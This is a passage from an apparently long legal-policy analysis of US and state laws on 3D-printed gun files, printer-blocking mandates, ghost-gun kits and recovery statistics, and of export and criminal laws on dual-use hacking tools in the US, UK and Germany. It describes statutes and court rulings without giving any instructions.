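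She would have applied strict scrutiny because the department restricted files based on their subject, covering gun designs but not designs for jewellery or model aeroplanes. She also rejected the comparison with DeCSS, because a gun design does nothing without other software, a printer, materials and someone who can finish and assemble the parts. She thought the files differed from blueprints only in degree.

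That described the Liberator fairly, but it fits newer equipment less well. Defense Distributed sold a desktop milling machine, the Ghost Gunner, that cut metal AR-15 receivers largely automatically. The department restricted exports of the files for making receivers with the machine, but not of the machine itself or its manual.

Jones's strongest evidence was the government's own past statements. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Justice Department lawyers repeatedly advised that reviewing unclassified technical data before publication would probably be an unconstitutional prior restraint. During Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption, a State Department official declared that the rules did not require such review for general scientific publications in the United States.

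The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case. In dissent, Judge Jennifer Elrod said the panel had allowed "perhaps the most egregious deprivation of First Amendment rights possible". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

### The 2018 settlement

A few months later, the government gave in, even though it had won at every stage. The State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files, to lift the controls on them temporarily while it wrote a permanent rule, and to pay almost $40,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs.

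The settlement surprised gun-control groups, but officials had been planning for years to move ordinary firearms off the munitions list. The Department of Justice had already cited the planned rules in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), which urged the Supreme Court not to take the case.

The files went back online on 27 July 2018. Washington and several other states sued in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the State Department's permission. New Jersey's attorney general had separately threatened legal action, and Defense Distributed took the files down again. In November 2019 Lasnik set the permission aside. He found that the department had not given Congress the required notice and had not adequately explained why it had changed its position on the danger.

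### The move to the Commerce Department

On 23 January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments issued the permanent rules. The departments moved most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns to the Commerce Department's list, reasoning that people can buy these guns in ordinary shops and that they give the United States no critical military advantage. Machine guns, silencers and magazines of 50 rounds or more stayed with the State Department.

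The move created a problem for gun files. The State Department treated posting a file as an export, but under the Commerce Department's exclusion for published material, a publisher could have escaped control by posting the file online, as Wilson had done in 2013.

The Commerce Department at first proposed to keep the exclusion unchanged. After receiving nearly 3,000 comments on its firearms proposal, many expressing concern about printable guns, it added an exception to the exclusion for gun files in the final version. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Commerce controls, explained in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) that the internet made these files unusually easy to distribute without trace.

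Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. Despite the exception, they argued that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, published by the gun-control group Everytown. The Second Amendment Foundation complained that the states had left it and Defense Distributed out of the suit to keep the First Amendment out of the argument.

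Judge Richard Jones granted the states a preliminary injunction in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020), three days before the rules took effect. He mainly faulted the procedure the Commerce Department had used to add its exception, but he blocked only the State Department's rule, and only for gun files. For more than a year, the Commerce Department controlled exports of the guns while the State Department still controlled the files for printing them.

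In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed the district court by two votes to one. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), Judge Ryan Nelson relied on a 1989 law that bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as munitions, which he read to include decisions to remove items. Congress had also exempted the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal rule. The court therefore never decided whether either department had acted reasonably. Judge Robert Whaley dissented, objecting that the new system would escape proper oversight.

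The 1989 law had earlier also prevented Defense Distributed, on the other side of the dispute, from challenging the government's decision to treat its files as munitions. Judge Edith Jones had considered that lack of review enough to make the licensing scheme unconstitutional. The injunction ended on 26 May 2021, and control of the files passed to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2021).

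The Commerce Department had narrowed the exclusion for published material by regulation, without a new act of Congress. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, anyone challenging a similar exception for another kind of code would probably have to argue that it is unconstitutional, rather than that officials followed a bad procedure.

### Which files the exception covers

The text in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to August 2026, keeps a file under export control if it meets all of these conditions:

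- It is software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, in one of the listed categories.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format.
- It is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or other equipment that uses it to produce one of those items.

The last condition matters most. A design file describes an object's shape, while a manufacturing file contains the instructions a machine follows to make it. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the exception against free-speech objections by stressing that it covered only functional files ready for a machine.

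A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) interpreted the condition more broadly, to include any design file that software can convert into a manufacturing file with little or no extra work. This closed an obvious loophole, but it weakened the free-speech defence, because people also use design files to study and modify objects.

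| Action | Result under the Commerce rules |
|---|---|
| Posting a ready-to-print pistol frame on a public website | Needs a licence |
| Posting a design file that software converts with little effort | Needs a licence |
| Reposting a covered file that has been online for years | Needs a licence |
| Posting a file for a rifle magazine only | Outside the exception |
| Publishing gun-making instructions in a printed book | Outside the exception |
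| Emailing a controlled file to a German living in Texas | Needs a licence under the ordinary export rules |
| Mailing a drive from one American to another within the country | No licence needed |

The licence requirement is close to a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies a "policy of denial" to applications, because anyone in the world, including people in embargoed countries, could download a publicly posted file. A publisher can avoid the requirement by limiting downloads to people in the United States and Canada, but it has to confirm their identity and location, and asking visitors to tick a box is not enough.

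Export controls on covered files, unlike trade secret protection, still apply however many people already have the files. But someone has to enforce them, and the operators of a foreign file-sharing site have little reason to apply for an American licence.

### An export law and a domestic worry

Much of the public alarm about the Liberator was about guns inside the United States. In 2013 the California state senator Leland Yee wanted to stop people from making guns that metal detectors would miss and that required no background check. The states that sued in 2018 and 2020 had similar fears about their own residents. An export law could do little to address these concerns. As Davis noted, Americans could legally make untraceable guns for their own use, and federal law would still allow this regardless of who won the case.

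The Commerce Department openly accepted this limit. Its rule left Americans free to give each other the files by hand or by mail. Defense Distributed had already shown that a publisher could easily use the mail. From August to November 2018, after the courts and New Jersey had forced its files offline, it took orders on its website and mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards.

In 2020 the group resumed distributing files online, this time through encrypted transfers to customers it had screened. According to the Third Circuit, the group excludes people outside the United States and, because of New Jersey law, people in that state without a federal firearms licence. The federal rules have therefore made one American publisher turn foreigners away, as an export control is supposed to, but have only inconvenienced most of its American customers.

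The mismatch also forced states worried about shootings and untraceable guns to argue in court about notice to Congress and the procedure for amending the U.S. Munitions List. When the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review changes to the list, it did not need to consider whether the files made anyone less safe.

### Was foreign access a real danger?

The government had reason to worry about foreigners getting the files. Americans can usually buy a better gun than they can print, so the files are more useful to people in countries with strict gun laws. Germany and the United Kingdom were among the countries where the Liberator was downloaded most, and London police warned in 2013 that anyone who made the pistol without authorisation could face arrest.

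The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2020 that printed guns had little military value, but argued that unrestricted files could help traffickers and terrorists and undercut American efforts to help other governments control weapons. Edith Jones had found an earlier version of this argument unconvincing. She thought the world was already full of small arms, and that censoring Americans to support other countries' gun laws would set a dangerous precedent.

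Better evidence of foreign demand came from a later gun, the FGC-9, a semi-automatic 9 mm carbine whose files appeared in 2020. A German known online as JStark1809 designed it for people in countries with strict gun laws and avoided commercially made gun parts. Police have since seized FGC-9s in several European countries. In 2023 a Finnish court convicted far-right extremists of terrorism offences in a case involving printed FGC-9s. In Myanmar, fighters resisting the army after the 2021 coup also made them, largely as a stopgap while they lacked conventional rifles.

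These cases support the government's claim that people abroad would use such files, sometimes for terrorism, but offer much less support for the claim that American export rules could stop them. JStark1809 drew on earlier work by an American hobbyist, so tighter control of American designs might have slowed him a little. But he worked in Germany and did not need an American publisher or licence to release his own files to the world.

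## What have state laws on gun files and printers achieved?

Federal export rules left Americans free to give each other gun files, so states that wanted fewer untraceable guns had to pass their own laws. New Jersey did so in November 2018, four months after its attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action.

### New Jersey's offence

The New Jersey statute makes it a crime to distribute design files or other digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun, receiver, magazine or other component. It applies when the recipient is in the state and isn't registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. A companion offence applies to unlicensed people who print these items. Both are second-degree crimes, which in New Jersey normally carry five to ten years in prison.

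The statute covers more files than the federal rule, which leaves out magazines. It defines "distribute" to include displaying, advertising or offering a file, whether or not anyone pays, according to the text reproduced in Blackman and Flores's petition to the Supreme Court. It also restricts what one American may send to another.

The attorney general had also urged the internet companies that served Defense Distributed to drop it as a customer. The statute had a more visible effect, because it led the Texas company to turn away unlicensed New Jersey residents. It is much less clear whether the statute kept the files from the state's residents, since they could still get copies from foreign websites.

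### The ruling of February 2026

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued in Texas in July 2018 and later added the new statute to their complaint. They then spent years arguing with New Jersey about where the case belonged. A Texas judge transferred the claims against the state to New Jersey in April 2021. A year later the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was wrong, but it had no power over the New Jersey court, so it could only have the Texas court ask for the case back. The New Jersey court refused three times. It dismissed the complaint in September 2023, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

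The plaintiffs argued that all computer code is speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, agreed with the older rulings on encryption and DeCSS that code can be speech, but she held that courts cannot assume it is. Anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the law burdens a particular use of code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

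Krause told courts to consider five things:

1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it and interact with it in practice;
3. who is communicating through it, and with what person or machine;
4. its purpose, which may be to perform a task, to express an idea, or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score, a score having no purely functional use, and thought an aeronautical chart was closer to code. American courts have treated such charts as products, like compasses, because pilots rely on the charts to fly and don't weigh them as arguments. Someone who prints a gun file without studying it relies on it in much the same way.

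The chart cases are an awkward precedent for a ban, though, because they were about who should pay when an error causes a crash. A court can make a mapmaker pay for a mistake without letting a state forbid accurate maps. Krause also did not explain how much weight each of the five factors carries, or how a court should treat a file that an engineer opens to study a mechanism and another visitor to the same website sends straight to a printer.

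The plaintiffs also argued that the statute was too vague, because a file that "may be used" by a skilled programmer could be useless to someone else. A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids. Krause replied that the statute depends on what a file can do, not on its holder's skill. A jury can decide whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part, and a defendant gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt. The plaintiffs had already conceded that the statute clearly applied to some of their files.

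They lost their Second Amendment claim because nobody in the case had alleged trying to print a gun and being prevented by the law.

### What the court did not decide

The free-speech claim failed because of gaps in the complaint. The plaintiffs had listed many file formats without explaining which ones could operate a printer, what information each contained or how people used them. Some of the files were plain text about federal gun laws, and the New Jersey statute doesn't restrict such files. Krause could not tell whether the "files concerning" the Liberator pistol were manufacturing instructions or a history of the gun.

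The complaint also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, which Krause thought was too general to assess. The trial judge had told the plaintiffs what was missing and invited them to rewrite the complaint. They declined, presumably because they wanted a ruling that such files count as speech without further proof. The dismissal is final, so they can't add the details and refile.

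Some headlines made the decision sound much bigger than it was. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026) explained in its text that the company had not disclosed key details about its code, but most readers of the headline would have assumed that the judges had approved the ban. Everytown Law, the legal arm of the gun-control group Everytown, went further with *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026).

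The Third Circuit left open whether gun files are protected speech. It said it had no occasion to consider the specific properties of design and manufacturing files, which may not fit the usual division between source code and object code. If the files are speech, the law's validity would depend on which level of scrutiny applies, whether the statute is a prior restraint and whether it restricts too much, and the court did not reach those questions. Vagueness was the only constitutional claim that New Jersey defeated on the merits. Another publisher could bring the free-speech claim again with a fuller description of its files.

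Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". The ruling did leave the question open after more than seven years of litigation, but the plaintiffs had declined a chance to provide what the judges needed to answer it.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026. In August, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the New Jersey court had to send it back to Texas, and when the First Amendment covers computer code.

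Blackman and Flores argue that Krause considered the function of code at the wrong stage. They prefer the Sixth Circuit's approach, in which courts consider function only when the government tries to justify a restriction. They compare this to how courts treat threats and incitement, which cause practical harm but are still analysed as speech before courts decide whether the state may punish them. They also object that Krause's test makes a plaintiff explain an unfamiliar technology in expert detail before the case has properly begun.

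Blackman and Flores also argue, as Judge Edith Jones did in 2016, that gun files do nothing by themselves. The argument is weaker for files that a milling machine can follow with little help.

Krause openly rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. Two weeks after her ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive, applied the five factors and refused temporary protection to CTRLPew, a company that runs a gun-file website.

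But this would be an awkward case for settling the matter. The Sixth Circuit ruled on a professor's source code, but nobody has yet established what most of these files are. Blackman and Flores reply that more technical detail would not remove the conflict over the legal test. Even if they win, the lower courts would still have to decide whether New Jersey can justify its statute. The state might succeed under intermediate scrutiny, as the film studios did against DeCSS.

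According to the petition, New Jersey's attorney general named Wilson at the signing ceremony and warned, "we will come after you." Wilson's lawyers could use this to argue that officials were targeting a particular publisher and his message as well as a dangerous product.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court requested a response on 24 September, according to its docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). Such a request usually means at least one justice thought the petition worth a closer look. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

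### File bans and lawsuits in other states

New York passed the broadest recent file law in May 2026, as part of its budget. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using* (2026) reported that the law bans selling or distributing digital gun designs. It also bans possessing them with intent to make guns or certain other items, such as devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, without a manufacturer's licence.

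New York's possession offence solves one problem with New Jersey's approach, because prosecutors don't need to find or reach the person who supplied the file. But they have to prove what the owner meant to do with it, and they will probably learn about a file only after searching someone's computer for another reason.

California has focused more on people who help others make guns. State law makes it a crime to knowingly aid or facilitate unlawful gun-making, including with a 3D printer, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The state also allows civil suits over gun-making code, which require less proof than a prosecution and can end in a court order to stop. In February 2026, California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the people behind two file sites, the Gatalog and CTRLPew. CTRLPew asked a federal court in Florida to protect it from Chiu, but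 the request failed.

A civil suit works best against an identifiable operator with something to lose, as the film studios found with DVD-copying software. New Jersey has also sued a seller of physical products. Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller* reports that the state accuses the defendant, a Pennsylvania man, of being one of the largest suppliers of products for making ghost guns, which have no serial numbers.

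### Printers that refuse to print guns

Laws in New York and California also aim to make manufacturers sell 3D printers that check each job and refuse to print gun parts. Such a printer would resemble an AI model trained to refuse some requests, because the maker builds in a restriction that the owner may want to remove.

Nobody yet sells a printer that meets such a legal standard. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes software that would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject close matches. One method would compare shapes and dimensions. An employee of Physna, an Ohio company that develops shape-matching software, said this kind of search was mature and ready to be used for this purpose, but his company could profit if legislators accept that claim.

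The printing industry is much more doubtful. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals would change their designs or print somewhere else. Kerry Stevenson of the trade site Fabbaloo points out that gun parts often have the same geometry as harmless ones. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill, whose model looks somewhat like a gun.

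Gun parts are rare enough among printed objects that even an accurate filter would annoy many people. Suppose that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches every gun part but also wrongly rejects 1% of other jobs. It would block about 100 innocent jobs for each gun part. The real numbers are unknown, and the mix of jobs would differ between a machine shop and a teenager's bedroom. Legislators could demand fewer false alarms, but a more lenient filter would miss more gun parts.

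Printers also normally receive only a long list of movements, which software on a computer produces by cutting the design into thin layers. A check inside the printer has to reconstruct the object's shape from those movements, while a check on the computer works only if the owner uses approved software. Sending every design to an outside server to be checked would raise the privacy concerns that critics have already voiced.

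These difficulties shaped the final laws. New York's requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if an expert panel finds that the technology isn't feasible. California's bill originally required the state Department of Justice to write a standard and set deadlines in 2028 and 2029. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* explains that after printer users objected, legislators changed the bill to await a standard from ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards for industry.

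Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law on 26 September 2026. According to Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, the Department of Justice must look for an ASTM standard until 1 July 2027 and, if one appears, has 24 months to publish guidance. The guidance might therefore not arrive until 2029. The main duty on manufacturers can't start until ASTM acts, and the law exempts existing machines (Udinmwen, 2026, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). Decker put the number of 3D printers worldwide at more than 3 million, and most will probably keep working for years.

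Legislators also expected some owners to defeat the block. A June version of the California bill banned knowingly selling or giving away a modified printer in the state (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). This closely resembles a ban on distributing modified AI models, but it would be easier to enforce because someone has to alter, store and ship each printer, whereas anyone can copy a modified model at almost no cost.

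### Kits and physical parts

Before printers became cheap and reliable, people who wanted an untraceable gun usually bought a kit of pistol parts with an almost finished frame, which they completed with ordinary tools. Sellers treated neither the kit nor the unfinished frame as a gun, so they didn't add serial numbers or check buyers' backgrounds.

In 2022 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) extended its rules to some gun kits and unfinished frames and receivers. Sellers of these products had to get a licence, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Federal law still lets people make a detectable gun at home for their own use, including by printing it, generally without a serial number.

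Kit makers and gun owners argued that the agency had gone beyond the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The act covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described a pistol kit that a novice had turned into a working gun in 21 minutes. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, they had to show that it was unlawful for every product it covered, so one kit that met the act's definition was enough to defeat their challenge. Gorsuch did not decide how unfinished a kit must be to fall outside the act.

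In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, declared key parts of the ATF's rule unconstitutional. He had struck down the rule once before, but the Supreme Court upheld it, considering only whether Congress gave the ATF the power to make it. This time, O'Connor held that the rule violated the Second Amendment and was too vague, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026).

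The ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise and equipment, to decide whether someone can "readily" finish a part. O'Connor thought this left people unsure when a piece of plastic became a firearm. Krause had upheld New Jersey's wording against a similar complaint six months earlier. A file either can or can't program a printer to make a gun part, while an unfinished frame gradually becomes easier to complete, which helps explain their different conclusions.

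Under O'Connor's order, the ATF can't apply those parts of the rule to Defense Distributed or to anyone who belongs to the Second Amendment Foundation. The order also covers people who join later, so a person can apparently gain its protection by signing up.

Physical parts are in some ways easier to control than files. A kit seller needs a factory, stock, a payment service and a way to ship boxes, and each sale uses up a kit. Cities and states sued Polymer80, a Nevada company that dominated the market, and it closed in 2024. Its existing products remained, but it could no longer make new ones. When Defense Distributed took its files down in 2013, other people still had copies, and anyone could copy them again.

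### What the recovery figures can show

When police recover a gun in a crime, they can ask the ATF to trace it to its first buyer. The federal count of untraceable guns comes from these requests, so it leaves out guns that police never found or never submitted. It also depends on officers recognising homemade guns and recording them correctly, and they have probably become better at both.

| What officials or researchers counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
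|---|---|---|
| Privately made guns submitted for federal tracing | About 1,600 in 2017 | Nearly 27,500 in 2023 |
| Ghost guns recovered as crime guns in California | 2021 level | 37% lower in 2025 |
| Printed guns recovered in 20 US cities | About 30 in 2020 | More than 300 in 2024 |

The federal figures do not separate printed guns from kit guns, as an Associated Press report on the printer laws notes, but people often cite their rise as evidence of a printing problem. Local figures suggest that kits accounted for most of the rise. When Baltimore sued the kit maker Polymer80 in 2022, the city said the company's products made up about nine in ten of the ghost guns its police had recovered since 2020. Baltimore may not be typical, and it was making a case against the company, but if its figure is right, printed guns were at most about a tenth of the ghost guns recovered there.

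The count for 20 cities comes from Everytown, which also sponsored California's printer law. It suggests that printed guns were rare in 2020 and that their number then grew quickly, though some of the increase may reflect better identification by police. Printed guns can still be used in serious crimes. Police say the gun that killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 was probably printed.

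The kit rule took effect in August 2022, but the federal count continued to rise. Police had submitted about 19,000 privately made guns in 2021, so the count grew by an average of roughly 20% a year over the next two years, compared with about 85% a year between 2017 and 2021. The slowdown is consistent with the rule having started to work, but fast growth also commonly slows as numbers get large. Guns recovered in 2023 could have come from kits sold before the rule. The series ends too early to show any effect of the Supreme Court's 2025 decision.

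The California governor's office said that the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell 17% in 2025 and 37% since 2021, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Those figures imply a fall of about 24% between 2021 and 2024, so most of the decline came before *VanDerStok*.

The controls on kits may well explain part of the fall in ghost-gun recoveries, but their effect is hard to isolate. California tightened its own law on unserialised parts in 2022, the federal rule began the same summer, and the lawsuits against Polymer80 followed or were already under way. Gun violence was also falling, so police might have recovered fewer guns of every kind. The governor's office reported that gun homicides in California fell 19% in 2025, slightly more than ghost-gun recoveries did that year. A better test would compare ghost guns as a share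 of all recovered guns in states with and without such laws, before and after each law began.

The printer laws did not contribute to California's decline, because their main requirements have not yet taken effect. The file laws are harder to rule out as a cause, but the decline began before California's 2026 lawsuit against the file sites, and most of the guns in the earlier counts seem to have come from kits. New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, wrote after the Third Circuit's ruling that the state had been "protecting NJ from 3D printed guns for eight years". New Jersey did make Defense Distributed turn away its residents, but nobody has published figures showing that this reduced the number who printed guns.

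If stricter control of kits pushes some buyers towards printing, the total number of ghost guns in a state could fall while the number of printed ones rises. California's totals and Everytown's city counts fit that explanation, but they cover different places and years. Printers also became cheaper and better over the same period, which would have increased the number of printed guns even if kits had stayed easy to buy.

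## How do laws on hacking tools protect security research?

Companies hire testers to attack their own systems, and these testers use much of the same software as criminals. A program that guesses passwords works the same way whether or not the computer's owner agreed to the test. Tools that remove AI safeguards pose a similar problem, so a law on either kind of software has to distinguish between people who run identical code.

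Governments have tried to restrict hacking tools by controlling their export and by making it a crime to supply them. Researchers objected to early versions of both approaches, and diplomats and judges later narrowed some of these rules.

### Spyware and the 2013 export control

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that had loosened its encryption controls in 1998, added items related to "intrusion software" to its export control list. The main target was commercial spyware. Just Security, a legal website, gives the example of FinFisher, whose parent company marketed it to secret police as a way to install spyware covertly through flaws in software updates.

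Intrusion software is software that someone has specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also do at least one of the following:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it;
- alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Controlling the software would have made any infected computer a potential export violation, according to a Wassenaar presentation. For a product like FinFisher, the control covered the system that police use to run the spyware, not the copy on a victim's phone. The members also controlled the "technology" (in export law, technical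 know-how) for developing intrusion software.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, considered the controls narrowly tailored to surveillance products. But Privacy International, which also campaigns against spyware, warned in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the controls on development software and know-how could unintentionally cover legitimate security products.

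### Why the American draft alarmed researchers

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules for applying the new controls (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2015). Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions beyond work for the US government. The draft expressly covered products for penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission) and unpublished research on how to exploit weaknesses. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

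An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and many serious exploits fit the definition of intrusion software. A researcher who explained one to the maker of the flawed product could be passing on technology for developing intrusion software, which would be an export if the maker was abroad or its engineer was a foreigner. The export rules did not cover published research, so a researcher might have needed a licence to report a flaw privately to the company that could fix it, even though publishing the same information would not have required one.

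The bureau expected to grant broad licences and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the controls covered far more than spyware, that licensing would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. Privacy International agreed in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the draft lacked strong, clear protections for researchers.

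### The renegotiation and the 2021 rule

The United States dropped the draft and reopened the international text. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed on three changes:

1. They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", to focus the controls on tools for malicious use.
2. They excluded know-how that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack.
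3. They excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) brought the revised controls into American law, with effect from 2022. It also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send controlled tools to most countries without a licence. Among private recipients in China and some other countries, the exception covers banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries, as well as anyone responsible for fixing a particular flaw or dealing with an attack. It generally excludes those countries' governments, even when they are responding to an attack. Exporters also cannot use it if they have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

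The law firm DLA Piper argued that the exception in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) depends so much on the facts of each export that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. The bureau instead estimated that, among exports in the new categories, about 1,010 shipments a year would qualify for the exception and only 50 would need a licence application. Its estimate of the whole rule's annual paperwork cost, $2,520, covers only the half hour or so needed to fill in each application. It excludes the time a lawyer spends working out whether a company needs to apply, which was DLA Piper's concern. The shipment numbers are also rough, because the bureau derived them from general trade data rather than from sales of hacking tools.

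The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) made clear that an American can privately send an exploit to a foreign company, and explain how it works, so that the company can fix the flaw. This was the case that had worried researchers most. The bureau also considered tools for "jailbreaking" a phone, which resemble safeguard-removal tools because they remove restrictions that the manufacturer built in. Some commercial jailbreaking tools could need an export licence, but a publicly available one would not.

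The same exclusion covers any hacking tool that its author makes public. The Commerce Department removed printable gun files from this exclusion, but not intrusion software. Its rule on intrusion software therefore regulates companies that sell private tools, but not the free tools that criminals can download as easily as security testers can.

### Three criminal laws side by side

A criminal offence can cover free tools because it doesn't depend on an export. Many countries model this offence on Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, known as the Budapest Convention. Since its adoption in 2001, 76 countries have joined the convention, according to *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime* (Bartoli, 2025). The convention requires members to criminalise hacking, intercepting data and sabotaging computers, and Article 6 extends this to supplying tools for these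 crimes.

The United Kingdom and Germany each wrote their own offence, and the wording differs. The British offence is in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, and the German one is in section 202c of the criminal code.

| Law | What the program must be | What the supplier must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | "designed or adapted primarily" for committing a computer crime | Intends that someone use it for such a crime |
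| UK, section 3A | Any program or data | Intends it for use in a computer crime, or believes such use is "likely" |
| Germany, section 202c | A program whose purpose is to commit a computer crime | Is preparing such a crime, by the supplier or by someone else |

Article 6 requires prosecutors to satisfy both a design test and an intent test. This was a compromise, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*. The drafters thought a ban limited to tools designed exclusively for crime would be almost impossible to enforce, because a defendant could always point to some lawful use. They also rejected a ban that would cover every tool and depend only on the supplier's intent. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing and lets countries opt out of the offence for programs altogether.

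Section 1201, the American law on digital locks, can impose liability for a tool's design alone.

### How Germany's constitutional court read "purpose"

Section 202c took effect in August 2007. A program's purpose depends on the people who make and use it, so testers could not tell from the text whether the law covered their software. The government at first added to the uncertainty by stating that the law could cover a program even if crime was not its only purpose. It later assured parliament that the law did not cover "dual-use" tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses. A parliamentary committee added that courts should follow the treaty and cover only programs made primarily for crime. Parliament then passed the text unchanged, so the statute does not include these assurances.

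A security company's manager and a computer science professor were among those who asked the constitutional court to strike down the offence. The manager's company tested clients' networks with their consent, sometimes using malware from anonymous hacker forums. The professor put security tools for his students on his website, where anyone could download them. He knew a few students had used such programs to break into other people's computers.

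The court declined to take up the complaints in May 2009, but its reasons gave both men most of what they wanted. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to commit a computer crime and that intention shows outwardly. Even a program especially suitable for crime isn't covered on that ground alone, so the offence doesn't cover dual-use tools. The court also held that testers may obtain real malware, even from a dubious source, to check a system with its owner's consent.

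Different parts of this reading protected the manager and the professor. Some of the manager's programs were built for crime, so a test of design alone would not have protected him, but he did not intend to help a criminal. The professor was protected because his tools were dual-use. His intent was harder to defend, because he kept publishing after learning that some students misused his tools, and German law can treat people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result and accept it.

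The text was no easier to read after the ruling. Three weeks later, a commentary in The Register (2009) still warned that the programmer's intent apparently did not matter.

### What a British supplier must believe

The British offence depends on what the supplier intends or expects, whatever the tool was designed to do. Supplying an ordinary administration tool is a crime if the supplier intends it to be used for hacking. A person who supplies a virus to an antivirus laboratory does not commit the offence as long as he doesn't expect criminal use. Parliament created the offence in 2006 under the title *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*. It originally covered people who obtained tools to supply them to others, and a later amendment added people who obtain them for their own crimes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

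The word "likely" is difficult to apply to published software. Suppose 10,000 people download a testing tool and one in 1,000 misuses it. The author should expect about ten crimes, so someone will almost certainly misuse the tool, but any given copy has only a 0.1% chance of misuse. Section 3A doesn't state whether a court should consider the probability for the tool as a whole or for each copy.

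The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, has issued guidance telling prosecutors to consider whether the author developed a hacking tool solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. Prosecutors have in effect added a design test that Parliament left out. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and prosecutors can change it without a vote in Parliament.

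### One testing tool under each law

Suppose a researcher publishes a free program that tests whether a company's passwords are easy to guess. She hopes companies will use it on their own systems. A year later, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network.

Under the American export rules, she needs no licence because the tool is public. The criminal's nationality makes no difference. If she had sold a private version to a Chinese government agency instead, she would probably have needed one, provided the tool was designed to deliver or control intrusion software.

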